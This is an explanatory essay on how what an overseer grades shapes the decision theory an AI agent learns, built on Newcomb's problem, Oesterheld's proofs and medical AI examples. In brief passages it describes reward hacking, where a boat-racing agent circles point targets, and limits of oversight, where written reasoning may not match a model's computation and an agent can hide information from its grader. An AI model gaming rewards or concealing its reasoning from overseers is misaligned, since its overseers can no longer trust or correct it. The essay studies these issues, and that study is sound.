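# How What an Overseer Sees Shapes the Decision Procedure of the Agent It Trains

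## Overseers, agents and the three things that can be graded

Many AI systems learn to make choices from grades, and many employees' pay depends on them. The overseer is the person, program or model that assigns the grades, and the agent is the AI system or employee whose choices are graded. Over time, the grades shape the agent's decision procedure, the rule it uses to get from its beliefs and goals to a choice. How they shape it depends a good deal on what the overseer looks at. In outcome grading, the overseer looks at what happened after the agent acted; in action grading, at the choice itself, before or without seeing its results; and in reasoning grading, at the steps of reasoning the agent gives for its choice.

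Suppose an assistant program advises doctors in an intensive care unit. A patient is in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and is already receiving one drug to raise it. The assistant recommends adding a second drug. One overseer waits to see whether the patient recovers and grades the advice on that. A second overseer, a senior doctor, reads the recommendation the same afternoon and marks it right or wrong. A third reads the assistant's stated reasons and marks each one sound or unsound.

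The overseer who waits for the result needs no opinion about the drug. She sees that the patient died with the second drug, but not how the same patient would have fared without it. Patients sometimes die after good advice and recover after bad advice, so she needs many patients before the luck averages out. The senior doctor has no result to go on, so she relies on her own expectations. If she wrongly believes that the drug ruins the kidneys, she gives good advice a bad mark, and no later recovery corrects it. The colleague who reads the reasons knows how the assistant argues, but not whether the patient lived, and she cannot tell from the text whether those reasons produced the recommendation. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, caution that a language model's written reasoning need not match the computation inside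 it.

### The three kinds of grading in medical AI

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, built something close to this assistant with outcome grading. They trained a model on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. For each hour of a patient's stay, the model could start vasopressin (the second drug) or hold off. The grade combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ-failure score and the dose of the first drug, norepinephrine. On records from other hospitals, the resulting rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while the doctors had started it in 31%.

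Someone still had to decide what counted as a good outcome. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the grade took off 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, and that the small rewards can add up. Counting only those two weights, twenty-one hourly reductions outweigh one death, and the model followed patients for up to 120 hours. The model also had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. A patient who recovered because of vasopressin could therefore look the same as one who recovered because a surgeon had drained an abscess.

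Language models for medicine mostly learn in another way. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, describe the usual methods, which reward the model for a correct final answer or train it towards whichever complete response graders prefer. Engineers often call a reward for the final answer an "outcome" reward because the answer is the outcome of the reasoning, but this reward doesn't depend on what happens to any patient. The grader compares a recommendation with an answer key, so this is action grading, and the grade reflects whatever the people who wrote the key believed about treatment. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* draws a related contrast. Models that imitate doctors' choices pick up the doctors' habits and ignore how the patients did, while models trained on patients'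 results may recommend clearly different treatments from those the doctors would give.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grades reasoning with a checklist of 15 yes-or-no criteria developed with clinicians. A judge model applies the relevant criteria to each step, checking whether the agent posed a clear clinical question, found relevant evidence, weighed it, applied it to the patient and reviewed the conclusion. The judge's input is the step and the evidence just retrieved, and a separate reward covers the final answer. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that check medical reasoning, uses a simpler rule. Graders give a plus to a step that is medically correct and logically sound, and a minus to one with a clear error.

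Grades for reasoning and grades for answers can differ because, as Bhatt and Zitnik observe, a model can reach the right answer by a path that no guideline supports, or follow a guideline faithfully and still give the wrong answer for the patient at hand. Two doctors may also reach the same decision by different valid routes, so an overseer who knows only one route will mark down the other. Uesato and colleagues give an example from school arithmetic, in which a man goes out three times a day, changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. Their model correctly answered 12, after writing that there are "2 days in a day". In such arithmetic problems the reasoning steps are the model's only actions, so grading its actions is the same as grading its reasoning. A medical assistant both argues and recommends, so its reasoning and its actions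 can be graded separately.

### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

The agent receives the grade as a number, called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy to earn more reward. The agent tries actions, the overseer scores them, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely.

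Suppose the assistant recommends the second drug half the time for a certain kind of patient. If recommending the drug earns an average reward of 0.7 and recommending waiting earns 0.4, each round of training makes the assistant slightly more likely to recommend the drug, until it almost always does. The assistant receives the reward only as a number, with no indication of whether it was given for a patient's recovery, a doctor's approval or a well-argued note.

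For a language model, the "situation" is the text so far. Uesato and colleagues treat the model as a policy that takes the problem and the steps already written and produces the next step. Because people grade slowly, developers often train another model to predict their grades and let it score the agent instead. This reward model acts as the overseer, and it can repeat errors in the human grades it was trained on.

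### The employer's version of the problem

Economists call this situation the principal-agent problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes its usual form, in which effort is a burden to the worker and the employer cannot observe it directly, so a rational worker cuts corners. The standard remedy is to pay for results. An employer can pay a salesperson based on sales without knowing how to sell. But sales also depend on luck, and a recession can reduce the sales of someone who worked hard, so the employer has to pay extra to make up for that risk.

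An employer who pays for conduct, such as making calls and following a script, does not penalize a salesperson for a recession, but she must already know which conduct leads to sales. If the script is bad, the salesperson will follow it anyway. An employer who pays for a written justification of each decision has to judge arguments, and she cannot be sure that the salesperson did not decide first and write the justification afterwards.

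Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract and find that both leave things out for much the same reasons. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has no provision for a hurricane that wipes out the crop. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

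The parallel between employees and AI agents is weaker when it comes to the source of their goals. An employee already has her own goals when she takes the job. A commission works by appealing to those goals, and she keeps them if the employer withdraws it. In AI, the designer sets the agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "a seemingly critical difference", but they add that a conflict of interest can arise as soon as the stated reward differs from what people actually want.

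Training also changes the agent itself. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever habits of recognising and acting led to the reward. The agent need not come to want reward. Training does not simply copy the overseer's goals into the agent either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes such an agent's goals as generalizations from its training data, rewards, prompts and environment.

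Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen prefer to model AI agents as if they maximized money, partly because the firms that sell them do. They also concede that an AI agent's response to incentives depends on its training. This seems more important than the model, because a reward, unlike a bonus that changes what an employee does this quarter, can change how an agent decides in cases that nobody graded.

### What an overseer can pass on

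Besides her goals, an overseer may pass on a decision theory, a bias or a blind spot. A decision theory is a general rule for ranking actions, given a set of beliefs and values. Two overseers can agree on every medical fact and on how good every result is, and still rank two recommendations differently because they use different rules.

A bias is a consistent slant in what the overseer believes or in how she weighs it, such as the senior doctor's mistaken fear for the kidneys. An attitude to risk also counts as a bias here, although it need not be a mistake. Suppose one treatment adds two years of life for certain, and another has equal odds of adding five years or none. The second adds 2.5 years on average, but an overseer who dislikes gambles may still grade the first higher.

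A blind spot is something the overseer does not see, so it never affects the grade. If nobody records pain after patients go home, two treatments that differ only in that pain earn the same reward, and training does not favour the less painful one.

These problems are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. More information removes a blind spot and often corrects a false belief, but it does not settle a disagreement over decision theory, as the standard puzzle in the field shows.

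### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this. We assume the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the reliability that Oesterheld (2019) uses for illustration in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*.

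| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action that, taken as evidence about the world, gives the highest expected value. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it is not:

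- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an agent that follows EDT takes one box. With these sums, the predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The predictor filled the box or left it empty yesterday, so the agent's choice cannot change what is inside. If the probability that the million is there is *p*, taking one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so a CDT agent takes both.

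EDT ranks actions by E[U | *a*] and CDT by E[U | do(*a*)], where U is utility (here, dollars) and *a* is the action. The plain bar stands for conditioning, which means treating the action as a fact one has just learned and asking what else is likely to be true given that fact. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for intervening, which means setting the action from outside, so that only its effects change and its causes stay as they were. Conditioning on one box puts the probability of the million at 0.9, and conditioning on two puts it at 0.1. Under intervention, the probability is *p* in both cases.

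Hospital records show why the distinction is useful. In the data that Kalimouttou and colleagues used to test their rule, the median organ-failure score was 6 when shock set in and 9 at the hour when doctors started vasopressin. Someone who learns only that a patient received vasopressin should therefore expect a sicker patient than average, but this doesn't mean that the drug makes patients sicker. The two theories would often agree at the bedside, because a doctor who has read the chart already knows how sick the patient is, and her own decision adds no further evidence. The agent in Newcomb's problem seems to have no comparable information. Some philosophers reply that its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires can fill that role, in which case even an agent following EDT would take both boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, critics object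 that not every agent has that much self-knowledge.

The main defence of EDT is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and money was the only aim. Defenders of CDT answer that the one-boxers owe their wealth to the predictor, who filled the opaque box before they chose. A friend who could see inside that box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, compares the one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but did not get rich by flying business. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years.

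According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that, before the prediction is made, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that taking both is rational once the boxes are in place. An overseer who trains an agent before any prediction is made may therefore have reason to want a one-boxer, even if she is convinced of CDT.

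A Newcomb-like problem is any choice that is evidence about something it does not cause. Such problems are more common than Newcomb's predictor, which nobody meets in ordinary life. Suppose two prisoners each decide, out of contact, whether to confess. Both serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing is better for each whatever the other does, so CDT leads to confession. Now suppose that the two think alike and that each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. The expected sentence is then 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for a prisoner who confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years for one who stays silent, so EDT leads to silence. Oesterheld notes that successful software normally exists in many copies, which may put AI agents in this position far more often than people.

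An overseer who counts the money after the agent chooses its boxes can read the reward off the result. If she learns only which boxes the agent took, she has to estimate what the choice was worth, using either E[U | *a*] or E[U | do(*a*)]. With the first formula, she awards 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. With the second, she awards 1,000 more for two boxes than for one, whatever *p* she assumes. Oesterheld calls an agent that maximizes its overseer's score "approval-directed" and proves that when the overseer sees only the action, her formula determines the agent's choice, whichever of the two decision theories the agent itself follows.

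## When the overseer's decision theory overrides the agent's

Oesterheld derives this result from a causal model of a single decision. The agent acts, the overseer looks at some part of the world and computes a reward, and the agent, which knows how she will compute it, picks the action with the highest expected reward. The model has six parts:

| Variable | What it stands for | In Newcomb's problem |
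| --- | --- | --- |
| *A* | The agent's action | One box or both |
| *H*, past part | Whatever in the history of the world influenced the agent | The disposition that the predictor studied before filling the box |
| *H*, future part | Whatever the action can influence | The money the agent leaves with |
| *O* | What the overseer observes of the world, apart from the action | The payout, or nothing |
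| *K* | Private information that the overseer uses to compute the reward | How much she values a dollar |
| *R* | The reward | Her estimate of what the choice achieved |

The past part of the history makes a problem Newcomb-like, because the agent's disposition led both to its choice and to the predictor's decision about the box. The model includes private information because some of a human overseer's values may be hard to express in a form the agent can use.

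An overseer could reward an action for its own sake, for instance by giving a point for every honest answer, whatever it leads to. Oesterheld leaves such rewards aside and assumes that the overseer estimates a utility *U* that depends only on the history of the world. She can compute the estimate in two ways:

- EDT overseer: *R* = E[U | *a*, *o*, *k*]
- CDT overseer: *R* = E[U | do(*a*), *o*, *k*]

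The small letters stand for the particular action, observation and private information in the case at hand. The agent cares only about the reward, and it too has two ways of choosing:

- An EDT agent picks the action with the highest E[R | *a*].
- A CDT agent picks the action with the highest E[R | do(*a*)].

An overseer and her agent may therefore use different decision theories, and the model shows which one governs the agent's behaviour towards *U*, what the overseer actually cares about.

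### The causal overseer's dilemma

An overseer who believes in CDT has trouble choosing between the reward formulas. CDT is a theory of how to choose, and its defenders accept ordinary evidence once the choice is over. After an agent has taken both boxes, a causal decision theorist expects it to find only $1,000, as an evidential decision theorist does. If she expected more, she would be disagreeing about the predictor's accuracy rather than about rational choice. Both therefore accept the conditional expectation, E[U | *a*, *o*, *k*], as the accurate estimate of what the agent achieved.

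But the agent will use the same formula to weigh its options before it acts. If the overseer gives accurate rewards, 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, she teaches the agent to take one box, a choice she considers a mistake.

Her alternative is to report estimates that she doesn't believe. Suppose that, before learning what the agent did, she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. The causal formula then gives a reward of $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. If the agent takes one box, she believes it has made $900,000 on average, so her report is $400,000 too low. If it takes both, she believes it has made $101,000 on average, so her report is $400,000 too high. The rewards still rank the two actions correctly by her own theory.

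Oesterheld suggests that the overseer might accept the inaccuracy, since her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. An evidential decision theorist never faces this choice, because she uses the same formula to estimate and to choose. Many overseers would face it, if philosophers are any guide. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that 31.4% of the 931 responses to a 2009 survey of philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while 21.3% favoured taking one.

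### When the overseer sees the result

Suppose the overseer sees the payout before she grades. Once she knows that the agent left with $1,000,000, she no longer needs to know which boxes it took. In the model, this means that the action adds nothing to her estimate under either formula:

- E[U | *a*, *o*, *k*] = E[U | *o*, *k*]
- E[U | do(*a*), *o*, *k*] = E[U | *o*, *k*]

Either condition can hold without the other. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes a Newcomb problem with $980,000 in the transparent box, a possible $1,000,000 in the opaque one and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The conditional expectation is $990,000 whether the agent takes one box or both, so an overseer who sees only the agent's action learns nothing from it about the expected payout. The causal expectation is still $980,000 higher for taking both boxes.

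When both conditions hold, the two reward formulas give the same number, so the overseer's theory doesn't affect the reward. The rest of the proof uses the law of total expectation, under which someone's current estimate equals the average of the estimates she may hold after getting more evidence. For example, if a doctor gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery, and a test will change that estimate to 90% or 50% with equal probability, the average is still 70%.

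Before acting, the agent does not know what the overseer will observe or what private information she has, so it averages over both. For an EDT agent, the expected reward is

E[R | *a*] = Σ P(*o*, *k* | *a*) × E[U | *a*, *o*, *k*] = E[U | *a*].

For a CDT agent it is

E[R | do(*a*)] = Σ P(*o*, *k* | do(*a*)) × E[U | do(*a*), *o*, *k*] = E[U | do(*a*)].

Under the two conditions, we can use the agent's own formula inside the sum in each line, whichever formula the overseer used. The last step in each line applies the law of total expectation, which also holds for probabilities under an intervention. Each agent therefore maximizes *U* according to its own decision theory.

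In the 90% Newcomb problem, the reward is the payout, so the EDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both. Voters can also be overseers who reward actual results. Oesterheld cites evidence that electorates often reward or punish incumbents for what has already happened.

This can happen even if the overseer doesn't see the payout. The proof uses the two conditions only to make the reward formulas agree, and the formulas also agree if she looks inside the opaque box. If it is full, she awards 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both; if it is empty, she awards 0 and 1,000. An EDT agent still takes one box, because its choice is evidence about what she saw, and a CDT agent still takes both. The agent's decision theory therefore determines the choice, even if the overseer looked before the agent chose.

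### When the overseer sees only the action

Now suppose that someone invests the money out of the overseer's sight, in things she values. She learns which boxes the agent took and nothing more. In the model, her observation adds nothing to what the action already tells her:

- E[U | *a*, *o*, *k*] = E[U | *a*, *k*]
- E[U | do(*a*), *o*, *k*] = E[U | do(*a*), *k*]

If the agent also knows the overseer's private information, it can work out the reward she will give for each action. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer knows it will get 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. It still believes that its choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, but its choice does affect the reward, because the overseer sees the action and bases the reward on it. Taking one box causes a reward that is 799,000 higher, so the agent takes one box for purely causal reasons.

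An EDT agent with a CDT overseer might see a listed reward of 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. Taking one box would still be evidence that the box contains the million, but the reward no longer depends on the million, so the agent takes both. Any agent that prefers more reward to less will choose the higher listed reward, even if it is risk-averse, because the listed rewards are certain.

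The proof also covers private information that the agent does not know. With an EDT overseer, an EDT agent's expected reward is

E[R | *a*] = Σ P(*k* | *a*) × E[U | *a*, *k*] = E[U | *a*].

With a CDT overseer, it is

E[R | *a*] = Σ P(*k* | *a*) × E[U | do(*a*), *k*] = Σ P(*k*) × E[U | do(*a*), *k*] = E[U | do(*a*)].

The second equality holds because the model assumes that the private information is independent of the action. Both results also hold for a CDT agent, because the action and the reward are connected only through the overseer's reading of the action. Setting the action therefore leads to the same expected reward as learning of it, so E[R | do(*a*)] = E[R | *a*].

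Together, the two situations give eight combinations. The last column applies them to the 90% Newcomb problem.

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory the behaviour follows | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result | CDT | EDT | CDT | Both boxes |
| The result | CDT | CDT | CDT | Both boxes |
| The result | EDT | EDT | EDT | One box |
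| The result | EDT | CDT | EDT | One box |
| Only the action | CDT | EDT | EDT | One box |
| Only the action | CDT | CDT | CDT | Both boxes |
| Only the action | EDT | EDT | EDT | One box |
| Only the action | EDT | CDT | CDT | Both boxes |

Oesterheld gives a less contrived example of an overseer who sees only the action. The agent's choice may correlate with the choices of similar agents in distant parts of the world. If the overseer cares about what happens there but will never observe it, she can only infer it from what her own agent did.

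In Newcomb's problem, the EDT overseer's agent usually ends up richer, which can make her influence look like an improvement. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem in which EDT looks worse. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose petting it adds 1 point, having the parasite subtracts 10, and half of those who pet kittens have the parasite, compared with a fifth of those who don't. An EDT overseer who sees only the choice awards 1 − 5 = −4 for petting the kitten and −2 for leaving it alone. A CDT agent then leaves the kitten alone to earn the higher reward, even though petting it cannot cause an infection.

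### When the overseer sees the payout only sometimes

Most real situations fall between these extremes, as Oesterheld acknowledges, but the proofs cover only the extremes. The following calculation is not in the paper, though it uses the same formulas. Suppose the overseer sees the payout with probability *q*, regardless of what the agent chose or what the box held. Otherwise she sees only the action and scores it by EDT. With *p* as the probability that the million is there, a CDT agent expects these rewards:

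- One box: *q* × *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × 900,000
- Both boxes: *q* × (*p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000) + (1 − *q*) × 101,000

Subtracting the two-box line from the one-box line cancels the terms with *p* and leaves (1 − *q*) × 799,000 − *q* × 1,000, which is positive whenever *q* is below 799/800. The CDT agent therefore takes one box unless the overseer sees the payout more than 99.875% of the time.

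Now let the overseer use CDT and the agent EDT:

- One box: *q* × 900,000 + (1 − *q*) × *p* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × 101,000 + (1 − *q*) × (*p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

The EDT agent's expected score is higher for taking one box than for taking two by *q* × 799,000 − (1 − *q*) × 1,000, where *q* is the probability that the overseer sees the payout. This difference is positive when *q* is above 1/800. If the overseer sees the payout in one case out of 400, the agent therefore takes one box, even though her causal scores in the other 399 cases favor taking two.

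EDT prevails over nearly the whole range in both pairings because the stakes are lopsided. By EDT's reckoning, the wrong choice costs $799,000, and by CDT's it costs $1,000. With more money in the transparent box, the balance shifts:

| Money in the transparent box | Advantage of one box under EDT | Advantage of both boxes under CDT | CDT agent with EDT overseer takes one box if | EDT agent with CDT overseer takes one box if |
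| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 | *q* is below 799/800 | *q* is above 1/800 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | *q* is below 1/2 | *q* is above 1/2 |
| $799,000 | $1,000 | $799,000 | *q* is below 1/800 | *q* is above 799/800 |

MacAskill and colleagues use much the same arithmetic to propose that a person who is unsure which theory is right should hedge. In one example, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. They argue that someone fairly confident in CDT should still take one box, because only the gum is at stake if CDT is right. They also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

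Their argument needs a common scale for value under EDT and value under CDT, and philosophers can dispute any such scale. An agent in the mixed case avoids this problem because the overseer has already converted everything into reward. The agent is unsure which kind of grade it will get, but it need not doubt its own decision theory.

MacAskill and colleagues add that, for an altruist, correlated decision-makers elsewhere raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. The same should hold for an overseer who cares about what happens to the agent's many copies. If ten copies each faced their own Newcomb problem and always made the same choice, and the overseer counted all their payouts, the stakes of one agent's choice would be $7,990,000 under EDT but still only $1,000 under CDT. A CDT agent with an EDT overseer would then take one box unless the overseer saw the payouts more than 7,990 times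 in 7,991.

### What the proof assumes

The law of total expectation applies only if the overseer's reward is an expected utility and the agent maximizes its expected value. *Approval directed agents*, a proposal on Arbital by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example of what can happen otherwise. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the others, the agent expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so it crosses. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1 point, a collapse is worth −1,000 and staying is worth 0. Crossing is then worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 on average, so an overseer who rewarded by utility would have kept the agent off the bridge. The problem is her scoring, since the agent would still cross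 even if both held the same decision theory.

The same law requires the overseer to know everything the agent knows. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why that is hard to guarantee, even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. For example, an agent that has solved a Sudoku puzzle may hand in only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle's easier parts or find other ways to fill the grid, but may be unable to tell whether the agent's partial solution belongs to any complete one.

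In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has learned that the predictor broke down and tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The agent's choice is then no evidence about what the box contains, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. An EDT overseer who hasn't heard about the coin still rewards the agent by the payout she expects, which is 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent therefore takes one box, as EDT recommends given her outdated beliefs. If she had rewarded it by the actual payout, it could have used what it knew about the coin.

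When an EDT agent has a CDT overseer who sees only the action, replacing P(*k* | *a*) with P(*k*) relies on the overseer's private information being independent of the agent's action. Suppose the overseer has already watched an exact copy of the agent face the same predictor, and the agent doesn't know what the copy did. She puts the chance of the million at 90% if the copy took one box and at 10% if it took both. The agent reasons that it will do whatever the copy did, so it expects 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. It therefore takes one box, even though the overseer uses the causal formula and sees no payout. An overseer of software could easily be in this position, because she may have watched many copies of the agent before.

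A standard causal diagram also cannot represent the dependence between copies of a program. Two copies give the same answer to the same problem even when no information passes between them, and knowing their shared code does not remove the dependence. Oesterheld therefore excludes such cases. The exclusion supports the step that equates E[R | do(*a*)] with E[R | *a*] for a CDT agent, which requires every link between action and reward to run through the overseer's reading of the action.

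One repair is to add the output of the shared program to the diagram as a common cause of both copies' actions. The proofs then carry over directly. Another is to add non-causal links, which would require a new version of CDT and new proofs, though Oesterheld expects the results to hold. Some philosophers would rather change the decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. Such an agent takes one box if the overseer bases its reward on the payout. If she sees only the action and announces a reward for each action, it should take the action with the highest reward, like any other agent that wants reward.

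All four formulas also assume a single decision, because "the action" must mean the same thing to agent and overseer. A series of actions can be treated as a single choice of policy, but an overseer who grades the actions one by one has to decide what each one is evidence of. Everitt and colleagues find that EDT has two natural extensions to a series of decisions, while CDT has one. One version of EDT conditions only on the agent's next action, and the other also conditions on all the actions it plans to take afterwards.

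Suppose the agent first opens a letter that reveals whether the opaque box is full, and then chooses. Opening the letter is no evidence about the box, but a plan to take one box regardless of the letter's contents is strong evidence that the box is full. An EDT overseer grading the first step could therefore give it quite different scores depending on whether she considers the step alone or the whole plan, and the eight-row table doesn't specify which score she should use. Oesterheld leaves open whether the results extend to sequences of actions.

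In the model, the agent also starts with a complete picture of the world and a fixed decision theory. This assumption makes little difference when the overseer sees only the action, because an agent that has merely learned by trial and error which action gets more reward will follow her theory without having one of its own. When she sees the result, the agent's theory determines its choice, so the proof depends entirely on the assumption. Training may itself produce that theory, and the result may not be pure CDT or EDT. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, show that one large family of learning methods can settle only on ratifiable policies, whose chosen actions are still the best ones once the world has responded to the policy.

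### When to assign the grade

Oesterheld concludes from the proof that a designer who wants the overseer to settle questions of decision theory should have her assign the reward before she observes anything new about the world. Christiano had earlier suggested, without a proof, that the overseer's theory would prevail in this case, and saw this as an advantage. According to Arbital, an AI built to pursue goals may be unable to correct a bad choice of decision theory on its own. If an agent instead does whatever its overseer would approve of, the choice isn't fixed in advance, and she can change her mind when a hard case comes up.

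The same proposal lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources an overseer might use when rating actions, which seems hard to combine with this advantage. If hindsight shows her how the agent's choice turned out, it moves her towards the situation in which the agent's theory prevails. Hindsight about other matters, such as how reliable the predictor has been with other people, would not have this effect as long as the agent has the same information.

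How strictly the overseer must follow the advice depends on her decision theory and on the stakes. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an EDT overseer could look at 99.8% of payouts before grading, and a CDT agent would still take one box. A CDT overseer with an EDT agent would lose control of the agent's choice if she looked at more than one in 800 payouts.

Grading early makes the reward less accurate, which Oesterheld warns may slow the agent's learning. An overseer who believes that the predictor is right 90% of the time will keep awarding 900,000 for one box even if the predictor has been tossing coins. Had she graded on payouts, she would have seen averages of about $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. But when her beliefs are correct, grading early could speed up learning. Her score for one box is always 900,000, while the payout is usually a million and sometimes nothing, so an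 agent graded on payouts needs many more attempts to find the average.

A designer who wants the overseer to use both the action and the result has to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory. The designer can set the overseer's theory by choosing a formula, but if the agent learned its habits from rewards, the designer first has to find out which theory, if any, those habits match.

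## Which decision theory reinforcement learning teaches when outcomes are graded

When an overseer grades results, the agent's own decision theory determines its choices. But an agent trained by trial and error may never have adopted a theory, and instead has habits that survive or disappear depending on the learning algorithm. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that an agent that repeats whatever has earned high rewards ends up acting as EDT recommends. Bell, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021) proved that a large family of learning algorithms can settle only on taking both boxes in their version of Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends. Both results hold because the predictors in the two cases respond to different things.

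### Repeating what has worked

No experiment can show what an agent that took one box would have found if it had taken both. Decision theories disagree about such counterfactuals, so experience may seem irrelevant to choosing between them. Oesterheld's note avoids this difficulty by considering a simple learning rule, often called the law of effect, under which an agent facing a problem that resembles earlier ones does what was followed by high rewards in those.

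Suppose a learner meets the 90% predictor 2,000 times, taking one box in half of the rounds and both boxes in the rest. Its winnings average about $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so from then on it takes one box. These averages estimate E[U | *a*], and the learner arrived at them without considering what its choice could cause. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but wrote it down because many people find this description of EDT surprising.

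### When the environment responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues begin with the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful days bring fewer accidents but somewhat longer journeys, so careful driving looks better. But if many such cars were on the road and everybody knew that they drove carefully, people would start to cut in front of them, journeys would get much longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. The other drivers would be responding to the car's policy, and an experiment that varied only the day's driving style could not have revealed this.

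In the environments that Bell and colleagues study, the reward and the next situation can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who knows the probability *p* that the agent takes one box, and who fills the opaque box with that same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The expected rewards are:

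- One box: 10*p*
- Both boxes: 10*p* + 5
- Average for the whole policy: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Always taking one box is the best policy. It earns 10 a round, while always taking both earns 5. But for any given *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

The theorem concerns value-based learners. These keep a running estimate of the reward that each action brings in each situation, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another. Suppose such a learner starts out taking one box 70% of the time. One box earns 7 on average and both boxes earn 12, so it takes both more often. By the time it takes one box only 20% of the time, one box earns 2 and both earn 7. Both actions now earn less than before, but the learner only compares them with each other, so it keeps shifting towards two boxes until it always takes both and earns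 5.

In the formula for the average, raising *p* from 0 to 1 adds 10 through the predictor's response and subtracts 5 because the agent gives up the transparent box. The predictor's response raises the reward for both actions equally, so the learner's comparison between them includes only the loss.

Bell and colleagues state the general result in terms of ratifiability, an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every situation *s*,

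supp π(· | *s*) ⊆ argmax<sub>*a*</sub> *q*<sub>π</sub>(*a* | *s*).

The left side is the set of actions that the policy takes with positive probability. On the right, *q*<sub>π</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the expected future reward of taking action *a* in situation *s* while the environment responds to π. Every action the policy takes must therefore be among the best available, with the environment's response to the policy held fixed.

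In their Newcomb problem, always taking one box fails this test, because at *p* = 1 taking both would earn 15 instead of 10. Any mixture also fails, because it sometimes takes one box when taking both would earn more. Always taking both boxes passes, because at *p* = 0 taking both earns 5 and taking one earns nothing.

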